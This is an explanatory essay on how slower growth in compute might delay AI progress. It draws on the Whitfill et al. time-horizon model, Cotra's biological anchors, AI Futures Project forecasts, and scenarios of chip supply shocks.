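Anyone who forecasts AI by extending a recent trend assumes, often without saying so, that its causes will keep growing at the same rate. If compute growth is one of those causes and it slows, the forecast dates will be too early. The size of the error depends on how closely AI's abilities follow compute.

### Dating AI by hardware

The roboticist Hans Moravec made one of the best-known hardware forecasts in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). He began with the retina because engineers had already written programs that detect edges and motion as it does. Those programs needed about a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s and suitable software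 to follow.

He was roughly right about the hardware. An H100 performs about ten times the 10¹⁴ operations per second he estimated, though it isn't cheap and a FLOP isn't exactly the same as an instruction. But his estimate covered only the computing needed to run a humanlike mind. Training GPT-4.5 at 10¹⁴ operations per second would have taken more than 30,000 years.

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Tom Davidson later extended her method in a report for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where she worked. He states the method's central assumption, that some amount of compute would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas and algorithms of 2020.

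Cotra used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a humanlike AI. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about a billion seconds, roughly the time it takes to grow up, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. All the nervous systems in evolutionary history performed perhaps 10⁴¹. She put most of her probability between these extremes, assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, and got a median date of about 2050. In 2022 she revised the median to about 2040.

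Algorithms have improved much faster than Ajeya Cotra assumed in her biological anchors report. At the standard estimate of threefold progress a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. Her lowest estimate of the compute needed to train humanlike AI was too low, since DeepSeek used more than that, over 10²⁴ FLOP, to train V3, which can't replace a professional. Nobody can test her highest estimate. If effective compute kept growing about 12-fold a year, it would take 16 years to get from her lowest estimate to her highest, and much longer if compute growth slowed. She therefore couldn't date humanlike AI from a good forecast of chip supply alone.

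### Tying the time horizon to compute

A newer approach relates compute to something researchers can measure. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the time horizon, the length of task that AI completes at a given success rate. Their first equation is

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation, which they borrow from the economics of innovation, describes how algorithms improve:

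dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is experimental compute. A larger λ means extra experiments help more, and a larger β means the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster. The equation has no term for researchers, human or AI. Under its assumption that compute alone limits research, self-sustaining acceleration cannot occur.

Suppose training and experimental compute both grow at a steady rate g on a log scale. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If compute grows too fast for this ratio to stay constant, algorithms speed up until they catch up, and if it grows too slowly, they slow down. The ratio settles when its top and bottom grow equally fast:

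β × (growth of A) = λ × g, so growth of A = (λ/β) × g

Whitfill and colleagues say this adjustment takes months. Now let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The first equation then gives

growth of Y = γ × (g + growth of A) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

If γ, λ and β are constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025. A constant γ makes F a power law, so each tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor.

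The estimates are about 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so the horizon grows 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.885 times as fast as compute on a log scale. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows 3.4-fold and doubles about every seven months, which matches the trend up to 2025.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that grow steadily have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one causes the other. OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, at about 1.6-fold a year, so a model in which hiring caused all the progress would have fitted the trend too. The claim that compute drives the time horizon comes from the equations rather than from the match.

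### A check on two families of models

If the theory is right, models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute should lie on a straight line when compute and time horizon are both plotted on log scales, and the slope should be the same for every set of methods. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with two model families that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated Qwen's from benchmark scores.

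The 30 data points covered about four orders of magnitude in training compute. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation. The largest models did slightly worse than the line predicted, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which gave the bigger models less text per parameter. Correcting for this with Hoffmann's scaling law raised the fit to 95%.

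A curve that flattens as compute grows fitted even better, at 97%. If the flattening is real, each doubling of the time horizon takes more compute than the last. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider evidence from two model families decisive, and they note that other theories would also predict a straight line. Both families came out before reasoning models, so they provide little evidence about what reinforcement learning adds.

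The same slope gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. METR's time horizons have risen faster than growth in training compute would explain. If algorithms account for the rest, algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5-fold a year. The 95% interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold, so this estimate may be close to the standard threefold figure only by chance.

### From a spending plan to dates

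To turn the formula into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues needed one company's past and future compute. They reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025 using its tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates, which meant guessing which chips it had used and how efficiently. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that the computing power a dollar buys would keep improving at its past rate. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028, and then its growth slows. They assumed the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue after 2030.

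| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% success | 4 years (2033, not 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% success | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after growth in compute has slowed. If the curve flattens, the delays are longer still, and even the ability to do one-week tasks arrives seven years late. If the curve steepens because each doubling gets easier, the delays are shorter.

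Adding human researchers to the model barely changes the result. When Whitfill and colleagues give labour two thirds of the weight in research, halving the growth of compute cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45%. They assume that research staff grows 1.6-fold a year, but AI systems could add research labour far faster, which would make the forecast too pessimistic.

The trend has also steepened since they wrote. METR reported a time horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. A 167-hour working month is 10.4 times longer, or about 3.4 doublings, which would take about 14 months at one doubling every four months. If compute growth immediately halves and horizon growth halves with it, each doubling takes eight months and the horizon reaches a working month after 27 months.

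At 80% success the horizon is about five times shorter, which adds 2.3 doublings. AI would then reach month-long tasks in 23 months at the faster rate and 46 at the slower one. The starting point of 16 hours is also uncertain. If it is off by a factor of 2.3, the largest systematic error ErnestScribbler considers, the date moves by about five months at the faster rate and ten at the slower one. ErnestScribbler also finds that counting failed human attempts raises the measured horizons by 28–47%, which would bring the date forward by up to about two months.

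### Why horizons sped up

The main difficulty for the theory is that time horizons grew faster after 2024, while growth in new chip sales slowed from about sixfold a year to 2.5-fold. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent horizon growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024.

Some of the change comes from better measurement. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the line steeper. But the new models METR has tested since have stayed on the steeper line, so measurement isn't the whole explanation.

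The theory is about the compute that a leading laboratory uses for research, so world chip sales are also the wrong input. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The company was still quadrupling its compute each year while growth in world sales slowed.

This explains why progress didn't slow, but not why it accelerated. A growing share of OpenAI's chips went to serving users, and its R&D compute probably grew between 2.4-fold and 2.9-fold in 2025. For that growth, the formula gives a doubling time of nine to eleven months. A doubling time of four months would require R&D compute to grow more than tenfold a year. Anthropic comes closer, since its fourfold growth in spending buys about six times as much compute each year. If research kept its share of that compute, the formula would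 give about five months.

Reinforcement learning fits the timing better. Developers started with very little of it and scaled it up quickly. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of training compute and a developer multiplies it by ten, total training compute rises by only 9%, but the model gets ten times as much of the training that teaches it to carry out long tasks. This can raise the time horizon much faster than total compute grows, but only until reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

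Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI governance at Oxford, estimated in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that developers could expand reinforcement learning about tenfold before it used as much compute as the main training run. They could then expand it tenfold again, because OpenAI had already used that much more compute for GPT-4.5. He added that horizons might keep rising because developers were spending more on running the models, and the benchmark largely ignores cost.

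AI-assisted research came too late to explain the change in 2024, though it may explain more of what followed. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica also reports that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that the estimate is 1.4-fold when other laboratories' models are included.

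Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any later speed-up. The public evidence for a speed-up is even weaker. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation.

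With compute growing fourfold a year and staff 1.6-fold, the version of the theory with a labour term gives a doubling time of almost nine months. If AI also quadrupled the staff's output every year, the doubling time would fall to about six months. Staff at Anthropic have claimed a gain of that size, but METR's survey found smaller ones, and even the larger gain wouldn't produce a doubling every four months.

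The acceleration refutes the assumption that one constant ratio links compute and time horizons, but not the weaker claim that, with given methods, slower growth in compute means slower progress. To refute the weaker claim, growth in a leading laboratory's R&D compute would have to slow sharply for several years while its models' time horizons kept growing as before. OpenAI's figures for 2025 weakly suggest such a pattern, but they cover only one year, when a new training method was spreading.

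The forecast dates depend on the explanation, as the next table shows. Each row starts from a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026 and assumes that the 80% horizon is one-fifth as long. A working year is 2,000 hours.

| What happens | Month-long tasks, 50% | Month-long tasks, 80% | Year-long tasks, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons keep doubling every 4 months | Mid-2027 | Spring 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| Doubling time returns to 7 months in January 2027 | Late 2027 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |
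| Growth halves in January 2028 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Late 2030 |
| Growth halves at once | Summer 2028 | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |

In the third row, the slowdown comes at the time OpenAI's spending plan implies, but it no longer delays month-long tasks at 50% success, because AI has already reached them by then. The four-year delay in the original forecast came largely from the slower trend that Whitfill and colleagues started with. All the dates are for tasks like METR's. If real work is harder than those tasks by as much as Naam's company data suggest, AI would reach the same abilities at work later, and a slowdown in 2028 would delay them more.

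### What current forecasts assume

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

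Evidence about chips played little part in this. The forecasters shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months in one case and 4.5 in the other. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thinks an automated coder would need from three years to one. That change removes 1.6 doublings from his forecast, or about six months at his new rate.

Their August 2026 update changed the dates only slightly and added two other methods, which extrapolate the leading AI company's revenue and how much faster AI makes programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

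This simple calculation has no term for compute, so it assumes that chips and everything else behind the recent trend will continue to sustain it. The group's full model does include compute. Discussing an earlier AI Futures Project forecast, one of the group's forecasters explained that compute and human labour grow more slowly in the later years, which extends the late end of the range. A chip shortage in the 2030s would therefore have little effect on an early median but would raise the chance of a very late arrival.

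Since August, the forecasts have also been conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, without government action to slow it. The group admits it hadn't thought much about this before, and that some of its forecasters had been assuming the opposite. The forecasts therefore don't account for pauses, regulation or security failures, which could affect when an automated coder actually appears.

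Ord objects to forecasts of this kind in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. His list of 14 common mistakes includes forecasting what could happen instead of what will, and assuming that inputs will keep growing at the same rate. He expected only a little slowing in 2026 and appreciable slowing from 2027. He and the AI Futures Project differ mainly over what comes after the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning. Ord thinks the easy gains will run out and further gains will require much more compute, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI researchers to produce new ones.

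The supply of chips could slow progress at about the same time or somewhat later. Epoch AI thinks developers could keep expanding training runs fivefold a year for a year or two after their total compute slows, by giving training a larger share of it. If lead times lengthen as Epoch projects, OpenAI's stock of compute, measured in dollars, would grow about 1.5-fold a year, down from 2.2-fold. Because chips also get cheaper, computing power would grow only about a third more slowly on a log scale. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, growth of the time horizon would slow by the same proportion.

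In a forecast for the Europe 2031 scenario, which builds on the one from AI 2027, growth slows more sharply. World AI capacity, measured in gigawatts, grows about 2.2-fold a year now but only 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because ASML can't make enough lithography machines. If chips keep doing 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year, the growth of computing power falls from about 3.1-fold to 1.75-fold a year, which is half the pace on a log scale. The result would resemble the third row of the table above, but with the change spread over several years.

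Epoch AI is more optimistic in *AI in 2030*. It argues that investment, hardware and energy supply can all keep growing exponentially until 2030, but counts a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not.

### Regulation and supply shocks

In one scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, government action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group says it recommends this outcome and doesn't predict it, so the ten-year delay is not evidence of how much delay a given rule would cause. The group's forecasting model may help answer that question, because since August it has simulated the leading AI model's training step by step, partly to estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute.

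A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its advanced chips, would restrict compute without anyone having planned it. As a rough illustration, suppose the war cut world output of AI chips by 90%. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, so capacity added that year made up about 62% of the total. Adding a tenth as much the next year would increase the total by only 6%, which is about 6% of the usual pace on a log scale.

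In Whitfill and colleagues' model, each year of war would reduce the growth in time horizons from three doublings to about 14%, delaying progress by 11 months. The delay is shorter if algorithms can improve partly without more compute. The earlier calculation for a year without chip growth gave a delay of 5.5 to 10 months, depending on how much algorithms rely on scale.

Developers could keep training runs growing at the usual rate for another year by taking chips from users and experiments, if a frontier run now uses about 5% of the world's AI computing power and could use about a quarter. Models released in the first year of a war might therefore look normal, even as the research behind later ones slowed.

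The shortage would also outlast the fighting if the plants were damaged, because new ones take years to build. Chips made during a research pause can be used to catch up afterwards, but production lost during a war would leave fewer chips for this.
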